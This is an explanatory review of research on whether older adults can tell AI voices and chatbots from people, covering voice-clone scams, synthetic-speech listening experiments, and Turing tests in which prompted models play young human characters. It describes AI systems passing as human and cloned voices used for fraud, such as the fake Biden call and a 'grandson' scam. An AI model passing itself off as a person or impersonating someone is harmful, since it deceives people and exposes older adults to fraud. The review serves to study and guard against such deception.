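# Can older adults tell when they are talking to an AI, and which safeguards help them?

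## What does detecting an AI mean, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now hold phone calls and text conversations that many people mistake for conversations with a person. An AI interlocutor is an AI system that someone converses with by text, voice or video, whether or not it is identified as an AI. Researchers have begun to test whether older adults notice these systems less often than younger people do. "Older" here means about 60 and over, though individual studies set the cutoff anywhere from 50 to 65. Researchers are interested partly because criminals can commit fraud with the same technology that pharmacies and banks use.

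Suppose a woman of 75 answers her landline. A young man's voice calls her Grandma, says he has crashed a car and asks for $4,000 for a lawyer by the end of the afternoon. Her decision whether to keep talking involves at least four questions: whether the speaker is a machine, whether the speaker is who he claims to be, whether the request is honest, and whether she should comply. These questions can easily have different answers, though people often treat them as one.

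| Who is on the line | A machine? | Who it claims to be? | Honest request? | Should she comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her grandson, after a real accident | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she can afford it |
| Her grandson, lying about why he needs money | No | Yes | No | No |
| A human fraudster imitating him | No | No | No | No |
| A fraudster's voice clone of him | Yes | No | No | No |
| Her pharmacy's automated assistant, about a prescription | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

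A voice clone is a synthetic voice (speech that a computer produces from text) made to sound like a particular person. If the woman could spot every machine, the clone wouldn't fool her, but the human impostor still could, and she might hang up on the pharmacy's automated call. She can also make the right decision without knowing whether the caller is a person or a machine, for instance by ringing her grandson on the number she already has.

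Several rows of the table match real calls. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in the United States got a call in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. That call combined a machine, an impostor and a dishonest request. *Estimation of the Cognitive Functioning of the Elderly by AI Agents* describes an honest machine, which answers a toll-free number that NTT Communications opened in Japan in 2022 and checks callers' cognitive function from what they say and how they sound. Mistaking an AI for a human does not always do harm. In *Feasibility and acceptability of Nenne Navi-AI*, a trial of a Japanese app that gives advice on young children's sleep, five of 23 interviewed caregivers believed that a human was sending the advice, although the researchers had told them at enrolment that it came from an AI.

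The account of the Biden call comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers also tested two of the four questions separately, using clones of 220 speakers made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. The listeners were aged 18 to 77. One group heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Another group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person about 80% of the time and recognised a clone as AI about 60% of the time, so a score on one question is a poor substitute for a score on the other. In most detection experiments, participants judge only whether the speaker is a machine.

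Anthropomorphism, a concept related to detection, is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People can do this without being fooled into thinking it is human. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses the "Garland test" alongside the better-known Turing test. The Garland test assesses whether a user will attribute consciousness to a system while knowing that it is artificial.

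Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. Someone is poorly calibrated if they trust an assistant as much after a run of wrong answers as before, or if they disbelieve one that is nearly always right.

### How researchers set up the test

In the simplest design, people listen to short recordings one at a time. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) used this design to compare adults aged 22 to 38 with adults aged 54 to 79. Participants heard each of 80 sentences once, half from human speakers and half from Google's WaveNet speech synthesiser. The researchers matched the two sets for length and pitch. After each sentence, participants typed the words to show they had listened, then picked one of six answers ranging from "Human voice (very confident)" to "Computer voice (very confident)".

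This gives many judgements per person on the same material, which a fair comparison of age groups needs. But unlike the woman on her phone call, the listener cannot ask anything, knows that some voices are synthetic, and has nothing to lose. The clips are also short, averaging about five seconds in Barrington and colleagues' study, compared with 40 seconds for the fake Biden call. Listeners in that study judged longer clips more accurately.

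In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to conversation. Their 397 participants listened to recorded dialogues, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether one of the two speakers was a machine. The machines were nine speech systems from 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make the comparison fair, the researchers evened out the pauses, dropped many human dialogues with interruptions, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. These steps make sense in an experiment, but they remove cues that a listener would have on a live call, where an odd silence may expose the machine.

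In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person (the interrogator) converses by text with a partner (the witness) and decides whether the partner is human. In the two-party form, the interrogator meets one witness. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each interrogator five minutes with either a person or an AI system. In the three-party form, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and picks the human. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this form on a split screen in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators can then compare the machine with a real person instead of with their idea of one, and they know that exactly one of the two is an AI. Because they can pick only one witness as human, a habit of answering "human" to everybody cannot affect the result. Someone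 who answers a real call has only one caller to judge and cannot make this comparison.

How well people detect an AI depends a good deal on the test's rules. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and in 37 games only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. They suggest that five-minute limits may explain why other machines passed. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that had passed the three-party test, so the difference in results could come from the model as well as the time limit. They also report a 15-minute rerun of Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which interrogators still identified the witnesses correctly in only 41% of games against GPT-5. Their own participants averaged 22 years of age, so the study does not show how slower or less practised typists would do with unlimited time.

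Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their Turing test figures probably understate how often people would be deceived in daily life, where nobody has warned them and they are thinking about something else. That seems right for a chat with a stranger, but it is less clear for a call from someone claiming to be a grandson. The interrogators in the test were questioning strangers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson and can ask the caller the name of his old dog.

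To find out whether people notice an AI without a warning, researchers must not tell them beforehand that one may be present. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people aged 18 to 65 into three-member text chats, under neutral names, to work on a task for ten minutes. They told participants that they would be working with other participants and did not mention that some teammates might be AI systems. Afterwards, they asked whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third answer. This method comes closest to daily life, though the question itself raises the possibility of AI. It measures what people can work out when asked, and a fraud victim may never be asked.

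The evidence so far makes it hard to say how much a warning affects detection. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 detection studies, includes one in which people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were 85% accurate, compared with 52% for people who did not. That study had 21 participants, all women, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The direction of the gap fits research described in a news report, *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), in which people who had no information about how a message was made assumed that a human had written it.

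### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers depends both on how well someone can tell AI from human and on how readily they answer "AI". Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these separately. When AI is the signal, calling an AI voice "AI" is a hit and calling it human is a miss. Calling a human voice "AI" is a false alarm, and calling it human is a correct rejection.

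The theory, as *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets it out, supposes that every stimulus produces some amount of evidence in the listener's mind. AI voices produce more "machine-like" evidence on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so no cut-off sorts the voices perfectly. The listener picks a cut-off and answers "AI" above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

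d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.645. A d′ of 0 means guessing. When AI is the signal, a positive c means a person leans toward answering "human", and a negative c means they lean toward answering "AI".

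Listener A calls 80% of AI voices and 20% of human voices "AI". A's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and the two z-values cancel in the formula for c, so c is 0. Listener B calls 50% of AI voices and 5% of human voices "AI". B's sensitivity is 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.65, and c is half of 1.645, or about 0.82. The two listeners can tell AI voices from human ones almost equally well, but out of 100 AI callers, A misses 20 and B misses 50, because B needs much stronger evidence before calling a voice "AI".

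Whether A or B is more accurate depends on how many callers are AI. If half of 100 callers are AI, as in many experiments, A is right about 80 of them and B about 72 or 73. If only five are AI, A is still right about 80 but mistakes 19 people for AI, while B is right about roughly 93. B would look like the better detector on an ordinary phone line, but would still miss half the AI callers. Accuracy measured in a laboratory therefore does not carry over to households where AI calls are rarer or more common than in the experiment.

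In the 2024 Turing test, interrogators were poor at telling GPT-4 from real people, but better than chance. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games and real people to be human in only 67%. They therefore correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook real people for an AI 33% of the time (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.34. The 54% figure alone looks like guessing because it leaves out how they judged real people.

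Some practical points affect how well studies can be compared. Herrmann and Cui treat the human voice as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so listener B's c would be −0.82. A hit rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z-value, so researchers adjust it slightly before calculating d′ and c. Estimating one person's d′ also requires many trials. If each interrogator in a two-party Turing test plays one game and gives one verdict, the results can describe the group but can't show whether someone who answered correctly was skilled or lucky.

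If older listeners miss more AI voices than younger ones, they may be less able to hear the difference between AI and human voices, or they may hear it but hesitate to say "AI". A warning that AI calls are common might reduce that hesitation while causing more false alarms, but it would do little for someone who cannot hear the difference.

### Age, birth year and who takes part

Suppose a 2026 study finds that 70-year-olds are worse than 30-year-olds at detecting an AI. The difference could come from ageing, or it could be a cohort effect, which is a difference that comes from when people were born. The older group was born in 1956 instead of 1996 and met its first talking computer at a different stage of life. Ghisletta (2025) explains in *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research* that no analysis of a single round of testing can separate ageing from cohort effects,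 because age and birth year are the same information when everybody takes the test in the same year.

Following the same people as they grow older holds birth year constant, but their age then rises in step with the date of the test. This is a problem here because AI voices in 2036 would differ from those in 2026. Researchers could reuse the old recordings, but they would then be testing people on voices that nobody encounters any more. Following several birth cohorts in parallel only partly separates the effects of age, birth year and test date.

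The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects* compared the two approaches on 31 traits in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. For seven traits, the difference between older and younger people at one moment was in the opposite direction to the change within people over time. Most of the seven were habits such as smoking, coffee drinking and exercise, and familiarity with AI may well be more like a habit than like blood pressure.

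Statistical comparison cannot separate the effects of ageing and generation in a single survey, because each generation is just a band of ages. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, surveyed 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77 about a simulated chatbot, and checked whether exact age or generation (Gen Z, Millennial, Gen X, Baby Boomer) predicted the answers better. A better fit for generation shows that answers change in steps instead of along a straight line, but ageing could produce steps too. The cause makes no difference to the woman on the phone, but it matters for forecasts. A cohort effect should fade as people who grew up with synthetic voices reach 75, while an effect of ageing would return with each generation.

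Many detection studies recruit participants through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), websites where people do surveys and small tasks for pay. Anyone recruited there has a connected device and can manage an online survey, as *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on U.S. older adults* notes of its 501 participants aged 60 and over. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* found that MTurk workers were almost 20 years younger than a national American sample and about twice as likely to have finished college. Older volunteers are also a select group. In *Lying to your doctor*, the Prolific participants aged 60 to 93 had an average age of 70, 93% were White, and about two-thirds had completed college or university.

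Researchers then narrow their samples further, usually for good reasons. Yan and colleagues included no one over 65. Cohn and colleagues left out the generation older than the Baby Boomers and required experience with voice technology. Herrmann and Cui excluded people with a hearing aid or a history of neurological disease, which rules out anyone diagnosed with dementia, and their older group averaged about 61. These samples miss the oldest people, the least connected and those with cognitive impairment, who probably find detection harder than the volunteers do. If so, the published differences between younger and older adults are too small for the population as a whole, though nobody can say by how much until someone tests the missing groups.

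## Can older adults hear that a voice is computer-generated?

In 2023, Björn Herrmann of Baycrest, a geriatric care centre in Toronto, published an early comparison of how younger and older adults hear synthetic speech, using Google's WaveNet synthesiser. According to Cohn and colleagues, the younger group was aged 20 to 38 and the older group 54 to 72. The older group found the synthetic speech more natural and human-like than the younger group did. They noticed it less often when nobody had told them it was there, and they were worse at telling it from human speech when asked to. When Baycrest (2023) announced the results, it warned that older adults might be easier to take advantage of, for instance through scam calls.

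The 2023 study did not explain the gap. Herrmann found no correlation between hearing ability and detection, but hearing loss remained an obvious possible cause because some loss is so common after 50. Herrmann and Cui tested this explanation more directly in 2025.

### Hearing and memory

People usually lose the ability to hear high-pitched sounds first, especially those above 4 kilohertz (kHz), roughly the top note on a piano. WaveNet speech also seems to contain less detail than human speech in that range. If younger listeners used this difference to recognize the computer-generated voice and older listeners couldn't hear it, hearing loss would explain the age gap. Removing everything above 4 kHz should then make younger listeners perform only as well as the older group.

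Herrmann and Cui tested this with 58 younger adults and 60 adults aged 54 to 79, using ten human and ten WaveNet voices. About half of each age group heard the full recordings, and the rest heard them without the high frequencies. The researchers analysed only the sentences that a participant had typed back perfectly, about three-quarters of the total, so misheard words can't account for the results.

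The results did not support the prediction. Older listeners were less able than younger listeners to tell the voices apart with or without the high frequencies, and removing those frequencies did not detectably change sensitivity (d′) in either group. Listeners were somewhat more likely to recognise a WaveNet voice as a computer when the high frequencies were removed, so those frequencies may have helped the voice pass as human.

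The filtered recordings are also the closest this research comes to a phone call, since a traditional phone line carries sound only up to about 3.4 kHz. The age gap would therefore probably persist on a landline, although a real call also adds noise and compression, which the experiment did not include.

Memory might also explain the gap, because participants had to type each sentence before they judged the voice, and an older listener could have noticed something robotic and then forgotten it while typing. In a follow-up, 26 adults aged 21 to 36 and 27 adults aged 53 to 74 judged the voice first and typed afterwards. The gap between the age groups was about the same size as before.

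Reluctance to say "computer" can't account for the whole gap between older and younger listeners. In the first experiment, the two groups recognised human voices about equally well, but the older group more often called WaveNet voices human. Older listeners did lean more toward answering "human" overall, but they also had a lower d′, which measures how well listeners tell the two kinds of voice apart, separately from any such leaning.

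### Prosody

Prosody is the melody, stress and timing of speech. It can turn "You're coming" into a question, or reveal that someone who says "I'm fine" is upset. Synthetic voices can vary less in prosody from one stretch of speech to the next than human voices do. Wester and Larrouy-Maestri, at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, compared eight human and eight computer-generated voices speaking German. They found measurable differences in intonation and timbre (the colour of a voice), according to the institute's announcement (2026). Spanish and Turkish speakers who knew no German rated the synthetic voices as more human than German speakers did, but they could still generally tell the two kinds of voice apart, so some of the evidence is in the sound alone.

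Earlier research had found that older adults are worse at recognising emotions from prosody, and Herrmann and Cui suspected that the same difficulty might make synthetic voices harder to spot. Their second experiment included 75 adults aged 23 to 37 and 86 adults aged 55 to 79. Participants first classified 48 sentences, spoken by six human and six WaveNet voices, as human or computer-generated. They also listened to 168 recordings of a young actress saying "Say the word" followed by an emotionally neutral word such as "pass". From her delivery alone, they had to identify which of seven tones she was using, including anger, fear and pleasant surprise.

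The older group's average d′ was lower than the younger group's by one standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the average older listener did worse than about 84% of younger listeners. The groups still overlap a lot. If you picked one person at random from each, the older one would be the better detector about a quarter of the time.

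Older participants were also worse at naming the emotions, even when they had heard the word correctly. People who were better at naming emotions were better at spotting WaveNet voices, both within and across age groups.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests how much of the link between age and detection runs through a third factor. Emotion recognition accounted for part of the link, but hearing and experience with voice assistants did not. Age still had a direct effect after allowing for all three. So prosody is probably part of the explanation, and other factors have yet to be identified.

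Herrmann and Cui's experiment can't show that poor prosody perception causes poor detection, because it measured everything at one time and changed nobody's ability to hear prosody. Something more general, such as how closely a person attends to voices, could improve both scores. The prosody task also required both hearing the melody of speech and understanding emotions, and Herrmann and Cui say their data cannot separate these skills.

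### How far the explanation reaches

The evidence against hearing loss as an explanation applies mainly to mild hearing loss. The researchers could not give a clinical hearing test online, so participants typed sets of three digits that they heard over a babble of 12 voices. From these scores, the researchers estimated that the quietest tones the older group in the second experiment could hear averaged about 20 decibels, compared with 7 for the younger group. Clinicians generally treat thresholds up to 20 or 25 decibels as normal. In the combined sample, people with worse hearing were slightly worse at detecting computer-generated voices, but this link disappeared within each age group. The study provides little evidence about 80-year-olds with moderate hearing loss, particularly because it excluded people with hearing aids.

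Both age groups rated their experience with systems such as Alexa and Siri about equally, and the ratings did not predict detection. That counts against the idea that older people haven't used voice assistants enough. But a single rating from 0 to 10 is a crude measure of lifetime exposure to synthetic speech, so a cohort effect is still possible.

The researchers also discarded nearly a fifth of their data, most often because a participant had typed too many words wrong. This sensibly removes people who weren't listening, but it could also remove people who have trouble following or remembering clear speech, including some of the older adults who find phone calls hardest.

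The participants who remained were online workers listening to unrelated sentences through headphones. On a real call, an older person could also consider what the caller says and whether it makes sense.

### Do newer voices produce the same gap?

Google introduced WaveNet in 2016. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes later systems that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Herrmann and Cui note that Google had released several updated voices since they collected their data, and they expect younger adults to find newer voices harder to recognise too.

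Studies with other voices disagree about the effect of age. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, ran an online game in which players judged whether recordings were real or deepfakes (AI-made recordings that pass for real ones). Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the game with many more systems. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025), in *Attractive synthetic voices*, asked people to rate emotional voices, and only afterwards asked which were AI. The voice-clone experiment by Barrington and colleagues also recorded listeners' ages.

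| Study | Synthetic voices | Listeners | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 13 systems from a 2019 test set | 472 players, mostly non-native English speakers | Accuracy fell steadily with age |
| Bruder and colleagues | Murf and Lovo voices from December 2022 | 75 Americans aged 19 to 76, average 39 | Accuracy fell with age |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 300 people, from a pool aged 18 to 77, average 35 | None found |
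| Müller and Choong | 138 systems, old and new | 1,768 players, in age brackets from 18 to 49 | No meaningful trend |

Neither study in the bottom two rows included many older people, so their results are weak evidence that the gap has closed. Müller and Choong compared age brackets that stopped at 49, so their finding doesn't apply to older adults. In the 2021 game, performance did decline with age, which the researchers attributed to either hearing loss or younger people's greater exposure to digital media. Herrmann and Cui's later experiments count against both guesses, at least for WaveNet voices.

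Barrington and colleagues provide the better evidence against an age effect. They estimated an effect of almost exactly zero, with a narrow margin of error. If accuracy changes in a straight line with age, the margin allows a loss of at most about four percentage points over 36 years, which would rule out a gap as large as the one for WaveNet. But with an average age of 35 and a standard deviation of 12 years, the sample can't have contained many people over 60. The estimated trend depends mostly on people in their twenties, thirties and forties, so it could easily miss a decline that begins at 60. The analysis also combined accuracy on real and cloned voices. If older listeners just said "real" more often, their gains on real voices would offset their losses on clones, and age would seem to make no difference.

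Bruder and colleagues used 32 recordings of the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", half from human actors and half from AI voices. Listeners could replay each recording as often as they liked. They recognised 86% of the human recordings and 55% of the AI ones. The correlation between age and accuracy was −0.43, so age accounted for a little under a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Older listeners did worse on both human and AI voices, which again looks more like difficulty telling them apart than a habit of answering "human". Listeners of all ages did worst on AI voices that sounded angry, perhaps because they still expect a machine to sound unemotional. This is worrying for calls in which the speaker claims to be in trouble, but the finding needs repeating because it comes from only 75 listeners and one sentence.

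The gap between older and younger adults probably extends beyond WaveNet voices. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of people aged 18 to 64 in which older German speakers detected AI-generated audio less often than younger ones. In the Max Planck announcement, Larrouy-Maestri says her group keeps finding that older adults hear computer-generated voices as more human, and the group plans to study why. The size of the gap for the best current voices is much less certain, and all of these age comparisons used recordings rather than live conversation with an AI.

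### The gap can shrink because everyone gets worse

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested only people aged 18 to 30 with no reported hearing problems, partly to keep the effects of ageing out of the results. The 172 listeners heard 20 real voices and 20 ElevenLabs clones, once each. They were right 54% of the time, slightly better than guessing, with an average d′ of 0.20. Their confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

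If young adults with good hearing can barely do the task, older adults can't do much worse. Suppose that older listeners always have 60% of younger listeners' sensitivity, that neither group leans toward either answer, and that half of the voices are AI. The gap in accuracy then depends on how good the voices are:

| Voices | d′, younger | d′, older | Correct, younger | Correct, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
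| Easy to detect | 2.0 | 1.2 | 84% | 73% |
| Harder | 1.0 | 0.6 | 69% | 62% |
| As hard as in Ivory and colleagues' test | 0.2 | 0.12 | 54% | 52% |

The older group has the same relative disadvantage in both rows, but the difference in accuracy is eleven points in the top row and two in the bottom row. A study would need a very large sample to detect a two-point difference. The 60% figure is only for illustration, as nobody has given Ivory and colleagues' test to people over 60.

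The choice of recordings also strongly affects how well listeners do. Barrington and colleagues' listeners, who were older on average, recognised 61% of ElevenLabs clones and 67% of real voices (a d′ of roughly 0.7). Ivory and colleagues' younger listeners did much worse on clones from the same company, but their clips were of speakers reading a set passage and averaged under three seconds, compared with more than five in Barrington and colleagues' study. Barrington and colleagues also found that unscripted speech was easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. Older adults tested on easy clips could therefore appear better at this task than young adults tested on hard ones.

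Phone scams usually open with a script. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used four scripted scam openings, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two men recorded them, and the researchers generated matching versions with two voices from Play.ht, a commercial service. Each script had a calm and an urgent version, all with the same "uhs" and "ums". The 22 participants judged 16 clips and got only 37.5% right. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

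Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ near zero and conclude that listeners could not tell the voices apart. That d′ doesn't fit well with the 37.5% accuracy. With equal numbers of human and AI clips, that accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about −0.6 or lower, which means that listeners heard some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One possible reason is that the human speakers sounded stilted when reading hesitations that someone else had written. The study used only two human and two AI speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The sample is also too small to compare age groups. The study does illustrate how easily a machine can reproduce the pauses and fillers that people take as signs of a human speaker.

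This could weaken the prosody explanation for newer voices, because an ear for prosody helps only while synthetic prosody differs from human prosody. In Ivory and colleagues' study, listeners who said they relied on inflection were more likely to judge voices real, but they were no more accurate. Those who listened for breathing did slightly better. Breathing was less helpful in Barrington and colleagues' study, where the weakest fifth of listeners mentioned it as often as they mentioned inflection. If the useful cues change with each new generation of voices, younger adults may lose the advantage they had with WaveNet.

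Listeners may still notice more than their answers show. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. When a recording was entirely synthetic, participants marked less than half of it. That is below chance by the researchers' measure, but the task is harder than choosing between "human" and "AI", because someone who marks only one suspicious second scores close to zero. Participants did rate the voice quality of real and synthetic speech differently. It is unclear whether older adults also sense a difference, or would act on it during a call.

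The woman whose supposed grandson phones her for money also has the advantage of knowing her grandson's voice, whereas the people in these experiments were judging strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) raises the possibility that a clone which fools strangers would be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, because people form detailed, robust memories of their partners' and friends' voices. That seems plausible for a long conversation with a grandson she talks to every week, but less so if he rarely calls or if the voice on the line is crying.

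### Suspicion may matter more than hearing

Once nobody can hear the difference between real and synthetic voices, how often a person is fooled depends on how suspicious they are. Results from the two versions of the deepfake game suggest that suspicion is rising. Between 2021 and 2026, players' accuracy on fake recordings barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

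Players do seem to have become more suspicious, as that conclusion says, but they probably also became worse at telling fakes from real recordings. If only their suspicion had increased, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real recordings. At the 2021 level of sensitivity, players who rejected 36% of real recordings would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the overall percentages, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. For voices from commercial services, which players caught 61% of the time, it was only about 0.65.

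Nobody has measured whether suspicion has grown as much among people over 60 as among younger people. If it hasn't, older people could keep accepting more AI callers than younger people do, even if the difference in hearing disappears.

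## Can older adults tell that a chat partner is a machine?

Hearing loss and difficulty with prosody can't put older adults at a disadvantage in a text conversation. They can also reread messages and ask questions, which most listeners in the recording experiments could not do. If older adults still notice machines less often in text, the reason must go beyond listening. For example, they might have different ideas about how a machine writes, or be slower to suspect that they are talking to one.

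Most of the evidence comes from Turing tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. They checked for an effect of age in each test, but found conflicting results.

### Turing tests give mixed results on age

Jones and Bergen (2023) ran the first test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, on a public website and recruited players through social media. In each of the 4,730 games they analysed, an interrogator questioned a single witness for up to five minutes. The most convincing version of GPT-4 passed as human in about half of its games, and real people did so in 66% of theirs. Interrogators' age did not significantly predict whether they answered correctly (p > 0.27). The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if age made no difference, and researchers usually call a pattern significant only if p is below 0.05.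 The result was similar when the researchers measured each interrogator's sensitivity (d′) instead of accuracy.

In 2024, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific. About 400 of them served as interrogators, playing one game each. This time accuracy fell with age (z = −2.24, p = 0.025). The z-value means that the estimated decline was 2.24 times its standard error, which is how much chance alone would typically move the estimate. Gender, education, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not predict accuracy.

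In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested two groups of interrogators, undergraduates averaging 20.9 years of age and Prolific workers averaging 39.1. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not just guessing. Age had no significant effect in either group, or in a 15-minute rerun with 205 more Prolific workers, who averaged 41.1.

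A far larger sample comes from an online game that more than 1.5 million people used in its first month, according to *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). Players chatted for two minutes with a person or an AI system and then guessed which it was. They guessed right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a machine. AI21 Labs, the company behind the game, reported that younger age groups guessed right slightly more often than older ones.

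According to The Jerusalem Post, the company's statistics covered the first two million conversations. With that many, even a tiny difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a difference in judgement. Jones and Bergen point out that players had only 20 seconds for each turn. Slow typists could find out less about their partner before guessing, and older players may well have typed more slowly.

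### The 2024 decline could come from less suspicion

The 2024 result is the only clear decline with age in a controlled experiment. The published figures imply that accuracy fell by roughly five percentage points for each ten years of age, though anything from under one point to about nine would fit the data. If the five-point estimate were right and the trend continued, a 70-year-old would be about 20 points less accurate than a 30-year-old.

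The decline could also be due to chance. Jones and Bergen tested five characteristics, and five independent tests have about a 23% probability of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if none of the characteristics has an effect. They had not predicted an effect of age and treated this part of the analysis as exploratory.

Even if the decline is real, older interrogators may have been just as good as younger ones at telling people from machines. The study had three AI systems and only one group of human witnesses, so about three-quarters of the interrogators were talking to a machine. This lowers the score of anyone who leans toward answering "human". For example, among people who can't tell the difference at all, someone who answers "AI" 60% of the time will be right in 55% of such games, while someone who answers "AI" 40% of the time will be right in 45%.

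This kind of bias could not affect scores in the three-party test, where age made no difference. That fits the idea that the older interrogators in the 2024 test were as skilled as the younger ones but less suspicious. The 2023 test fits it less well, because age made no difference there either, even though machines made up an even larger share of the witnesses (83% of the games analysed). Perhaps people who follow a social media link to a Turing test are suspicious at any age.

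In 2024, Jones and Bergen suggested instead that younger people's greater exposure to new technology might make them harder to fool. Their data give this little support, because interrogators who often used chatbots were no more accurate than those who rarely did, and the three-party tests produced the same result. In 2023, however, people who knew something about language models did better than people who knew nothing, and players improved with practice. An older adult who has never used a chatbot may therefore be at a disadvantage that the later studies did not show because their participants were too experienced.

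Ageing may not explain the gap between the two groups in the three-party test. In the published games combined, undergraduates picked the real human about 61% of the time, and Prolific workers, who were 18 years older on average, did so 47% of the time. The Prolific workers did worse against every version of every AI system. But the undergraduates were questioning fellow students, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Among the Prolific workers, age made no significant difference.

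### Hardly anyone in these tests was over 60

Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to pick out the machine is fairly uniform across the population. Their samples support this for people from about 20 to 55. If ages in each sample followed a bell curve with the published average and spread, the tests included roughly this many people over 60:

| Test | Interrogators | Average age | Estimated number over 60 | Effect of age |
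|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, 2024 | 402 | 35 | 5 | Accuracy fell with age |
| Three-party, undergraduates | 126 | 21 | 0 | None found |
| Three-party, Prolific, 5 minutes | 158 | 39 | 7 | None found |
| Three-party, Prolific, 15 minutes | 205 | 41 | 13 | None found |

By the same estimate, only about three people across all four samples were over 70. The real number could be somewhat higher, since online samples often include a few much older participants, but it would still be too small to describe older adults. As in Barrington and colleagues' voice-clone study, a decline that begins late in life could go unnoticed, and the downward trend of 2024 is weak evidence about people of 75.

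The tests that found no effect also do not rule out a modest one. With 396 games, the 15-minute test had about a 30% chance of missing a real decline of five points per decade. The five-minute test with Prolific workers had more games and also found no effect, so a decline that steep is unlikely in the three-party form. Both tests would usually miss a decline of two points per decade, which would add up to eight points between the ages of 30 and 70.

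### The machines played young people

The AI systems that did best in these tests all played young characters. In 2023 and 2024, the most successful character was a casual young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes. In the three-party test, it was an introverted 19-year-old who knew a lot about internet culture. The character made a large difference. Without it, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of games.

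The character a machine plays makes age groups harder to compare. A 25-year-old interrogator knows how 19-year-olds write to each other and might notice slightly overdone slang. A 75-year-old probably would not, but might quickly catch a machine that was playing a retired bus driver and got details of the 1970s wrong. If so, a test with a teenage character exaggerates the older person's disadvantage. But a teenager's manner might also seem odd enough to make an older interrogator suspicious, in which case the test would understate the disadvantage. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have younger and older interrogators question machines playing both younger and older characters.

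The youthful character does suit one situation that older people face. The woman from the earlier example might get a text instead of a call, saying that her grandson had lost his phone and was writing from a new number. She would expect slang and careless spelling from him, and might even find them reassuring.

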